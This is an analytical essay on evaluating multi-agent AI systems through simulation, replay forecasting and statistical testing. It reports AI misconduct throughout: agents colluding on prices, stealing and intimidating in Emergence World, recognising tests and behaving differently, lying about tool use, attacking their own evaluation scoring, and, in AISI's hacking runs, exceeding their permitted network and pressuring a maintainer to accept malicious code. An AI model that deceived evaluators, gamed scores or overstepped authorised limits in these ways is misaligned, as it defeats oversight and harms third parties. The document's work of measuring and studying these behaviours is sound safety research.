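Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with the basic prompt and in none of five when the prompt also advised sellers to value long-term returns. When a patient, reward-seeking persona was added to that advice, this happened in three of five runs. The last two results suggest that the persona matters, but chance could also explain the difference. If the persona had no effect and three of those ten runs were going to collude anyway, all three would fall in the persona group one time in 12.

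All three conditions allowed messages, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the collusion depends on messaging. Running the same sellers without the message channel would measure this. The experiment instead compares prompts, although Huang and colleagues describe their general method as holding prompts fixed and changing only how agents interact.

### Majorities and authorities

In one test of majority influence, Huang and colleagues gave ten agents a false news story about a revolutionary battery. Seven agents quickly gathered popular coverage, while three checked specialist sources. After five rounds, a summarising agent gave the verdict, wrongly calling the story true in six of ten runs. The researchers attribute these errors to pressure from the majority.

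The detailed records show that in four of the six wrong verdicts, most of the agents' judgements that took a side called the story false, so the summarising agent went against the majority. In a seventh run, the summarising agent correctly called the story false although most of those judgements called it true. The experiment shows that the summariser was unreliable, perhaps because it gave famous outlets too much weight, but it offers little evidence of majority influence.

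A second test isolates the make-up of the group much better. A moderator had to choose a remedy for an overheating phone. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow down the processor, while engineers who had found the real software fault wanted to fix it. The researchers varied which side had seven agents and which had three, and which remedy the moderator favoured at the start.

| Majority | Moderator first favours slowing the processor | Moderator first favours the repair |
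|---|---|---|
| Seven analysts, three engineers | Wrong in 2 of 4 runs | Wrong in 4 of 4 runs |
| Three analysts, seven engineers | Wrong in 1 of 4 runs | Wrong in 0 of 4 runs |

Across both columns, the moderator chose wrongly in six of eight runs with an analyst majority and in one of eight with an engineer majority. A gap this large in this direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the majority had no effect. The moderator's starting view made little difference. But seven engineers also supply more technical argument than three, so the moderator may have responded to the arguments rather than the head count. Giving both sides the same number of messages would help separate these explanations.

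In the authority experiment, which produced the starkest result, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines, and the third, a senior clinician with built-in biases, recommended a worse one. An auditing agent and a summarising agent followed. The team chose the guideline treatment in all ten runs when these two agents' prompts did not mention the clinician's standing, and the worse treatment in all ten when the prompts called the clinician highly experienced.

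Everything else stayed the same, so the label almost certainly caused the change in this team. But the label appears in two prompts, so the experiment has not isolated the effect of the clinician's message. To do that, the researchers would keep the label and remove the message. If the last two agents then chose the guideline treatment, the harm would depend on both the label and the message.

### What warnings achieved

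Huang and colleagues write that warning agents against collusion or telling them to behave fairly is often not enough. None of their three collusion conditions includes such a warning, so the reported rates neither support nor contradict the claim.

In their other experiments, instructions sometimes helped. The medical team's prompts stated that authorities can be wrong, but the team still deferred every time. When agents had to share out tasks, one run in six failed with a sentence saying that any unassigned task would make the system fail, compared with three in six without it. Telling agents to avoid overloading the server before pursuing their own results reduced the overload but did not end it.

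Pierucci and colleagues cite a study of competing sellers, from their own circle, which suggests that bans in a prompt may fail when collusion is profitable, while rules enforced by software during the run can reduce it. The shop should test a warning as one more condition. The simulation would show how much b falls when the decision agent is told to distrust precedent.

### Habits of a population

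*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied groups of agents without a central coordinator. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the agents settled on common conventions, and the groups developed biases even when their members showed none in isolation.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Agents meet in random pairs and each says A or B, hoping to match. An agent with no history says either with equal probability. After a mismatch, however, the agent that said B switches to A with probability 0.3, while the agent that said A switches to B with probability only 0.2. If x is the share of agents that currently say A, a random pair mismatches with probability 2x(1 − x), and each mismatch adds on average 0.1 agents to A's side. Since there are two agents in a pair, the share in the next round is

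x + 0.1 · x(1 − x).

A rises from 50% to 73% after ten rounds and to 96% after 30. Testing single agents without a history would show no preference.

The cause lies in how each agent reacts to a mismatch, and a tester could find it by giving an agent that history. But the tester would have to know which of countless possible histories to supply, whereas in a simulation the population generates them. If the refund service ran many decision agents side by side, the same process could move them all towards a lenient reading of "damaged", even if half of them had started with a strict one.

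### Handoffs and approvals

Group failures in companies often involve a limit that no single agent can see. Suppose the support, retention and billing agents may each grant a customer up to $40 in credit, and the company caps the total at $100. If all three grant $40, each stays within its own limit, but the total of $120 exceeds the cap, and the customer's request still counts as successfully handled.

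*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework developed largely at Microsoft, starts from this kind of case. For each risk, it names an operation, such as paying compensation repeatedly, and a property that must still hold afterwards, such as the cap. It classifies the result as an interaction failure only if there is a point where agents or their records meet, that point contributed to the failure, the property was actually breached, and recorded steps link these together. If the record doesn't show whether the property held, the case is left unassessed.

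The 13 listed risks include reciprocal approval collusion, in which agents approve one another's requests. In delegated authorisation violation, a privileged agent acts for another agent without checking what the original requester is allowed to see. False corroboration occurs when several reports repeat one source and a later agent counts them as independent confirmation.

Researchers can test some of these risks in five small simulated workplaces. In the one that handles compensation, five service agents deal with successive contacts from one customer, and a finance agent reviews requests above the service agents' limits. The agents can look up the payment history they need. The researchers vary the pressure to meet performance targets and check the payment ledger to see whether payments stayed within the cap.

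For each run, Ma and colleagues record separately whether there was an opportunity for the failure, whether an intermediate check broke down, whether the failure occurred, whether it reached the final outcome, whether something stopped it first, and whether the task was completed. This separation is worth copying because a log of final outcomes alone would not distinguish a system that often overspends but catches every case from one that never overspends.

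They report that individually reasonable actions repeatedly broke company-wide rules, and they use the recorded runs to guide repairs. One agent traces the failure without seeing the researchers' labels or scoring, another changes the workflow, and a third reviews the change before the researchers rerun the simulation. The rerun can show whether the failure has gone and whether the task still works. But a repair may alter several controls at once, so a successful rerun does not show which of those changes fixed the failure.

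Recorded steps can also mislead when the component sometimes fails on its own. In the refund service at its settled rate, the decision agent would have made ten of every 100 bad approvals even without a bad precedent. In the log, these ten may look just like the other 90, with a bad record retrieved before each bad approval. Engineers can estimate the split by replaying many of these decisions with the bad records removed.

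### Five worlds and one run each

Emergence, an American company that builds AI agents for businesses, ran a much larger simulation called Emergence World. According to the technology news site Verdict, the company placed ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days. Four worlds each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed models. The agents had access to more than 40 locations, over 120 specialised tools and live news. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

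| World | Outcome that Emergence reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | A "deliberative democracy" with no recorded violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 criminal events, and all ten agents dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | An elaborate constitution, 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| Mixed models | Factional conflict, with intimidation and theft by Claude agents |

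The totals are hard to compare because agents that die early commit no further offences. The Grok world averaged at least 46 criminal events a day while its agents were alive. If the Gemini world ran for the full 15 days, it averaged about 41 arsons and conflicts a day, though the two counts may not cover the same acts.

Verdict describes one world for each set-up and mentions no repeats. Claude agents stole in the mixed world, which proves that they can steal there, but a single run is very little evidence of how often they would do so if Emergence ran that world again.

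A comparison between single runs is weaker still. Suppose each world has a one-in-five chance of collapsing, whichever model its agents use. Exactly one of five worlds would collapse about 41% of the time, and observers would naturally blame the model in that world. The ten deaths aren't ten separate pieces of evidence either, because the agents shared a world and one death could lead to another. Without repeated runs, we can't measure how much two worlds with the same model would differ, though the models may well differ as much as the results suggest.

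Single runs could easily have misled Huang and colleagues in their price experiment. If their observed rates are the true ones, sellers collude in 20% of runs with the basic prompt and 60% with the patient persona. One run of each would then show collusion only with the persona 48% of the time, no difference 44% of the time, and collusion only with the basic prompt 8% of the time.

Emergence emphasises that Claude agents followed the rules on their own and broke them among other models, but the mixed world doesn't show that the other models caused the difference. A second Claude-only world might also have contained theft, and mixing the models changed several things at once, including the number of Claude agents and the amount of crime around them. A better test would replace one agent's model at a time and repeat each combination.

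Satya Nitta, the chief executive of Emergence, concludes that protections inside models will never be enough to keep such systems predictable. He argues that the systems need a separate safety layer built on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system obeys stated rules. Emergence has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents and the software that coordinates them, and customers who agree with Nitta will look for suppliers that offer such a layer.

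The reported worlds did not test hard limits. All five had the same rules, and none had a layer that stopped agents from breaking them. The case for hard limits is good on other grounds, as the shop's $50 cap shows. But if the simulator refused every attempt at arson, the count of arsons would be zero by design. A useful experiment would run each world several times with that refusal and several times without it, and count the harm that agents did by other means.

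## Whether simulated behaviour predicts deployed behaviour

If the refund service settles at a 10% error rate in a simulation, its live rate could still be 3% or 20%. The simulated customers may behave unrealistically, for instance by never losing patience. The stand-ins for outside services may lack faults that the real services have. The mix of cases may be wrong, with too few stories about damaged parcels. The run may end before the notes have had their full effect. The decision agent may also detect that it is in a test and act differently.

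### How closely simulated users match real ones

*When Talk Isn't Code* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that simulated users match real behaviour on only 6–8% of style dimensions. The figure comes from *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which measured something slightly different.

Zhu and colleagues took 600 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. For each one, GPT-4o extracted the user's goal and played the user in a new conversation with a second copy of GPT-4o. A third copy compared the new conversation with the original and judged whether the two users matched on each of five dimensions.

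| Dimension | Match when the simulator knew only the goal | Match when it also had a profile of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Expertise | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

The 6–8% is therefore the share of conversations that matched on all four dimensions, not the share of dimensions that matched. GPT-4o wrote polite, polished messages whatever the real user was like. The profiles helped by giving it instructions such as "repeat words for emphasis" and, where possible, examples from the user's other conversations. The test is strict, since a real person repeating the task wouldn't always match the original either. GPT-4o also judged its own imitations.

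Newer models score far higher on this test. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports an average match of 80.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 94.0% for a small model trained to imitate users, though its conditions may differ from the original test's. Other tests give very different results. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was the best general model at playing a user, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed as natural. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

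The behaviour of simulated customers probably matters more to the shop than their writing style. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6% of tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench when people played the customers and up to 77.8% when models did. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start, put up with the agent's mistakes and never became really frustrated.

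The shop's simulated customers also stayed until the end of their conversations, so the shop could not use them to estimate how many people give up after a wrongful refusal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports similar behaviour in τ-bench, where the simulated user ends a conversation only once its goal is met.

More realistic writing does not reliably fix this. When Zhu and colleagues gave the simulated customers in τ-bench profiles of real people, the agent's success rate fell by an average of only 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. But the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on which model played the customer. The shop should therefore check its simulated customers mainly on how often they appeal, give up or supply a missing detail.

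A comparison of simulated and real users should also cover whole distributions, as *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) does for eight features of a conversation, because a set of individually plausible simulated customers can still lack variety. Conversation length is easy to check. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while those simulated by a model given a persona and a goal averaged 7.9.

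### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and OpenAI built 26 tests for covert behaviour such as lying and sabotage, then trained models to avoid it. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. OpenAI has since written that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such tests, citing o3 as an example. Some of the fall may therefore reflect models recognising the tests.

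OpenAI later ran GPT-5.2 on the same suite. In 26.8% of runs, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being tested for alignment, compared with 0.018% of its conversations with real users (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

Models seem to have recognised tests more often in 2026. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and describes Claude Mythos 5's awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. According to the site, Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra less useful. Counts of such mentions are likely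 to underestimate awareness, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Recognition biases a measured rate only if it changes behaviour. Let r be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and d the share of live cases in which it does. Suppose it misbehaves at rate p₁ when it suspects a test and p₀ when it doesn't. The test then measures (1 − r)p₀ + r·p₁, while the deployed rate is (1 − d)p₀ + d·p₁. The difference is

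measured rate − deployed rate = (r − d)(p₁ − p₀).

Suppose the decision agent suspects a test in 80% of simulated cases and 5% of live ones. If it wrongly approves 2% of cases when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't, its overall wrongful approval rate is 3.6% in simulation and 9.6% in live use. If suspicion has the opposite effect and the two rates are swapped, the overall rate is 8.4% in simulation and 2.4% in live use.

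An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 supports the worry that models behave better because they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and harmful instructions, while results on other tests changed little. Another explanation in the passage is that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users.

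Models can also behave worse when they recognise that they are being evaluated. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents attacked mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. A similar model doing ordinary work would have had less reason to attack, because it would have had no score to improve.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but Astra's greater tendency to recognise tests could account for part of the difference. Discarding the runs in which Astra mentions a test would not show how much, because models may be most likely to recognise the most tempting cases as tests, and the remaining runs would then offer too little temptation.

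### Forecasting a release from old conversations

The shop can reduce several of these problems by replaying recorded cases instead of inventing them. It can then write down a predicted error rate before release and compare it with the observed rate afterwards.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether simulated behaviour predicts deployed behaviour on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They sampled conversations that users had held with the previous model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. A separate grader model labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic.

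Replayed conversations were hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests. The values of r and d in the formula above are therefore almost equal, which removes most of the bias even if recognition strongly affects behaviour.

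OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much more accurate than others.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
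| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was for a large fall in the rate of this behaviour, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

In 11 of 20 categories, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were closer to the observed rates than GPT-5.2's rates were, but they were no better overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 comparisons from three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so reusing old rates can also give a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of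 about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The largest error from reusing the old rates was a factor of about 5.

Replay did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predicting more accurately than the old rates did in 8 of 11 categories. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, and selecting them afterwards excludes the cases where assuming no change works best.

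Replay compares more favourably with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Among the larger changes, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the existing tests in 7. Replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it.

The team registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved its method after the model came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, before looking at the results. Neither set beat the old rates overall. Because the same grader labelled both sides, a close match shows that the grader flagged similar shares of replies, not that it caught all the misbehaviour.

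### Missing services and the wrong mix of cases

Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by the simulated environment from errors caused by a different mix of cases. To measure the first, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so any difference from its observed rates had to come from the environment. To measure the second, they compared those replies with its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they have since corrected.

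External services are harder to reproduce, because a replayed agent may need a file that has changed or a website that has moved. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. It had access to the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of network services. A third model then had to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one simulated run. It wrongly chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these resources.

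The mix of cases matters more when the recordings are old or come from a different kind of use. With WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tool use and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats and contains few such tasks. If the shop extended the service from clothing to electronics, its old recordings would likewise contain few relevant cases.

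### What an accurate average can hide

A forecast can accurately predict common errors but miss rare ones. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

Nearly equal totals can also hide errors in opposite directions. Li, Huang and colleagues asked models to act as network software in a conversation and also to write that software as a program, then attacked both. For software that looks up internet addresses, the attacks found 18 weaknesses in the conversations and 17 in the real programs. Only 14 appeared in both, so the simulation raised four false alarms and missed three real weaknesses.

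Replay may also miss long-run behaviour. Williams and colleagues replaced one reply at a time, and in preliminary experiments they gained little from simulating more turns. Replacing a single reply may be adequate for separate chats, but in the refund service every decision becomes part of the history for later ones.

Suppose the current decision agent has b = 0.38 and has settled at a 1.6% error rate. The shop plans to replace it with a model that makes the same share of unprompted mistakes, 1%, but follows precedent more closely, with b = 0.9. In a replay, the new model reads notes left by the old one, so its error rate is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.016, or about 2.5%. In the first live round it reads similar notes, and its error rate matches the forecast. From then on it reads its own decisions, and its error rate rises to 7.1% after ten rounds and eventually approaches 10%. To predict this rise,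 the shop would have to simulate many rounds in which the new model writes its own notes and reads them back.

### What a simulation supports without calibration

Often there is no past traffic to replay, because the service is new or the simulation covers a situation that has not happened yet. A simulation can still show that a failure is possible. One run in which the decision agent follows its own bad precedents is enough, if the live system could reach the same conditions.

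A simulation can also identify which link causes a failure. If the error rate rises only in the version with the notes, unrealistic customers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both versions had the same customers. Those customers could still change the size of the effect. Confirming that the same link matters in the live service requires the comparison with deployment data that Pierucci and colleagues call for.

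Simulation alone cannot give the deployed frequency, because that also depends on how often each situation arises. If w(c) is the share of live cases in situation c, and f(c) is the failure rate in that situation, then

deployed frequency = Σ w(c) · f(c), summed over all situations.

An uncalibrated simulation estimates f(c) only for the situations its designers included, and the estimate depends on how realistic those situations are. It provides no evidence about w(c). Suppose the decision agent wrongly approves 30% of simulated cases in which customers have told one another which stories work. Such cases add 0.03 percentage points to the overall error rate if they make up one in 1,000 live requests, and 3 points if they make up one in ten.

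Some decisions don't require knowing how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. If OpenAI had simulated many agents sharing a package store and seen them turn it into a message board, it could have removed the agents' write access without knowing how often deployed agents would do the same.

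## Testing distributions instead of single runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of those runs an agent went beyond the simulated network it had permission to attack and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used several false identities to press a maintainer into accepting it.

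A reader who picked one of the 122 runs at random would have had a 92% chance of not seeing this behaviour. In a distributional test, the verdict depends on the spread of an indicator over many runs.

### One rate and its interval

Ten of 122 is 8.2%. Another 122 runs would probably give a somewhat different count, so testers report a rate together with an interval. The Wilson interval works well for small counts. For an observed rate p̂ in n independent runs, its 95% limits are

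[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For AISI's runs, the Wilson interval is 4.5% to 14.4%. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when events are rare. For one event in 35 runs, it gives −2.7% to 8.4%, while the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 14.5%.

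The 8.2% figure is specific to AISI's test conditions. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI adds that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

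The rate also averages over very different models. Two of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5 runs.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
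| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | A count of zero needs its own treatment |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often, the overall rate would probably have been higher without any change in the models' behaviour. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same underlying rate, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

All these figures assume independent runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GitHub gave the runs shared state even though AISI had isolated their machines from one another. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would widen to 3.6–17.8%.

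### How many cases a comparison needs

Before a release, the shop mainly wants to know whether the new version of its service is worse than the old one. Their measured rates can differ by chance even if both versions behave identically. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in another set of hacking tests, GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. If GPT-5.5 also had 475 runs and the two models were equally likely to cheat, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five.

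Testers control two kinds of mistake when they plan a comparison. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. To distinguish rates p₁ and p₂ at those settings, each version needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. Distinguishing a 1% rate of bad approvals from a 10% rate takes about 100 cases per version. Distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300, because the difference is nine times smaller and enters the formula squared.

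These numbers assume that the shop knows which approvals are bad. The imperfect judge described earlier flags 80% of bad approvals and 5% of sound decisions, so it would report rates of 1% and 2% as 5.75% and 6.5%. The number of cases needed then rises from 2,300 to about 16,000.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) works out the same trade-off for benchmark scores. An agent's score typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across full passes over the same 500 tasks. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These extra passes reduce uncertainty about performance on those 500 tasks but provide little evidence of how the agents would compare on others.

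Running both versions on the same cases often makes a comparison more precise, because both face the same hard cases. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which the two versions differ. Suppose only the new version wrongly approves 18 of the refunds, and only the old version wrongly approves another 5. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), which uses McNemar's test on software-repair agents, points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed and so ignores how much outcomes vary between runs. The researchers therefore repeated some runs.

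### Cases that share a store

Suppose the shop tests the refund service in simulated worlds of 50 cases each. The cases in a world share a note store, so bad approvals cluster, and a second bad approval in the same world adds less information than one in a new world.

The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that lies between worlds, so it is 0 if worlds don't differ and 1 if every case in a world turns out the same way. With m cases per world, clustering multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect,

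1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 cases per world and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intervals widen by the square root of this factor, so here they would be 2.4 times as wide. The shop needs 5.9 times as many cases to recover the lost precision.

| Rates to distinguish | Independent cases per version | Cases per version in worlds of 50 | Worlds per version |
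|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | About 100 | About 570 | 12 |
| 1% and 5% | About 280 | About 1,650 | 33 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 | About 13,600 | About 270 |

Making the worlds bigger has limited benefit, because a world is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent cases, however many it contains. When ρ is 0.1, that limit is ten. In the scaled-down simulation with 500 cases a round, the last round of one world is equivalent to 9.8 independent cases. Ten worlds are equivalent to 98, which is just enough to distinguish 1% from 10% and far too few to distinguish 1% from 2%.

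The same arithmetic applies to agents that influence one another. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to convert a team of N agents into an equivalent number of independent ones. If ρ were 0.1, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board would be equivalent to about ten independent agents.

Testers have to estimate ρ from their own runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in a store that an agent writes for itself, reports a ρ of 0.077 across 360 runs, ten on each of 36 facts. That gives a design effect of 1.69 and raises the runs needed in one comparison from 97 to 164 per group. Its clusters group runs by fact, so cases that share a store could be more strongly correlated.

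When the design effect and the cluster bootstrap disagree, the paper uses the bootstrap. For the refund service, a program would draw worlds at random with replacement until it had as many as the original experiment, calculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those rates forms the interval. Drawing whole worlds keeps each world's cases together, which preserves their correlation. However, the interval is unreliable when there are only a handful of worlds.

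### Verdicts that can wait for more evidence

Software teams want to use test results to decide whether to release. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents an open-source tool that gives one of three verdicts. For the shop's 2% limit on bad approvals, the verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or below 2%, "fail" if the whole interval lies above it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Five bad approvals in 500 cases give an interval from 0.4% to 2.3%, which is inconclusive. Ten in 1,000 give 0.5% to 1.8%, so the service passes, although the observed rate is 1% both times.

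When comparing versions, AgentAssay fails the new one only if the observed drop in success rate is both statistically significant and at least δ, the smallest drop the team cares about. Bhardwaj claims that, with enough runs, this rule detects a true drop of δ with any power the team chooses. But if the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will fall below δ by chance about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of such drops however many runs the team adds. A team that wants to catch 10-point drops reliably should set δ well below 10 points.

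Running a fixed number of cases can be wasteful when the answer is obvious early. But if a team runs an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become more likely. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

AgentAssay uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows for repeated checks of the results as runs accumulate. Suppose the team wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%. The test keeps a running score. A success is 0.8/0.9 times as likely under the lower rate, so it adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.118. A failure is twice as likely under the lower rate, so it adds log 2, or 0.693. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. These limits keep the chance of failing a 90% agent to about 5% and the chance of passing an 80%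 agent to about 10%.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass. On average, the test takes about 54 runs if the true success rate is 90% or 80%, and about 80 if it is in between. (Bhardwaj reports averages of 52 and 34, but the paper's formulas give 54 for both.) A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 to answer the same question, so stopping early saves roughly half the runs when the true rate is 90% or 80%.

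Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in runs, from 100 to 22. Every agent in the comparison succeeded on every run, and an unbroken string of successes always ends the test at the same point, in this case after 22 runs. The 78% figure therefore applies to an agent that never fails. The baseline of 100 runs is enough to test one version against a fixed standard, but by Bhardwaj's formula, comparing two versions with the same error limits takes about 214 runs of each.

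According to AISI, its optstop tool continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. Stopping at a chosen precision suits a team that wants to know a rate, while Wald's test suits one that only has to decide whether to release the system.

### Sequential testing when runs affect one another

Wald's test, like the Wilson interval, treats runs as independent draws with a constant success rate. Bhardwaj acknowledges that cached replies and model updates during a test can break this assumption, and leaves multi-agent systems to future work. Shared state breaks it more thoroughly. If the shop runs the refund service case by case with its notes switched on, a sequential test may stop with a pass before the loop takes effect. Clearing the notes before each case would make the cases independent but also remove the loop.

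The shop can fix this by treating a whole world as one trial. A world fails if bad approvals in its last round exceed 2%. Suppose the shop wants to accept a service in which 5% of worlds fail and reject one in which 50% do, with the same error limits as before. Each failed world then adds 2.30 to the score and each world that passes subtracts 0.64, so two failures in a row are enough to reject the service and four passes in a row are enough to accept it. With b at 0.9, nearly every world would fail, and the shop would usually reject the service after two worlds, or 600,000 tool calls.

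### Comparing whole trajectories

An agent's behaviour can change between versions in ways that its success rate doesn't reveal. A new version may use a different tool, or take twice as many steps to reach the same answer. AgentAssay therefore summarises each run as a fingerprint of 14 numbers, which cover the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost.

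Hotelling's T² test compares the average fingerprints of two versions. Let d be the vector of differences between the averages and S the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies between runs and how the features vary together. With n₁ runs of one version and n₂ of the other,

T² = [n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)] · dᵀS⁻¹d.

Dividing by S expresses the difference in units of ordinary variation and gives more weight to unusual combinations of changes. Suppose runs with more tool calls usually have longer replies, with a correlation of 0.8. The new version makes slightly more calls but writes slightly shorter replies, each by a quarter of a standard deviation. With 50 runs of each version, neither shift is significant alone, but together they give a T² of 15.6, well above the 5% threshold of 6.2. T² would be only 1.7 if both features had risen by a quarter of a standard deviation, as they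 would if the cases had been a little longer.

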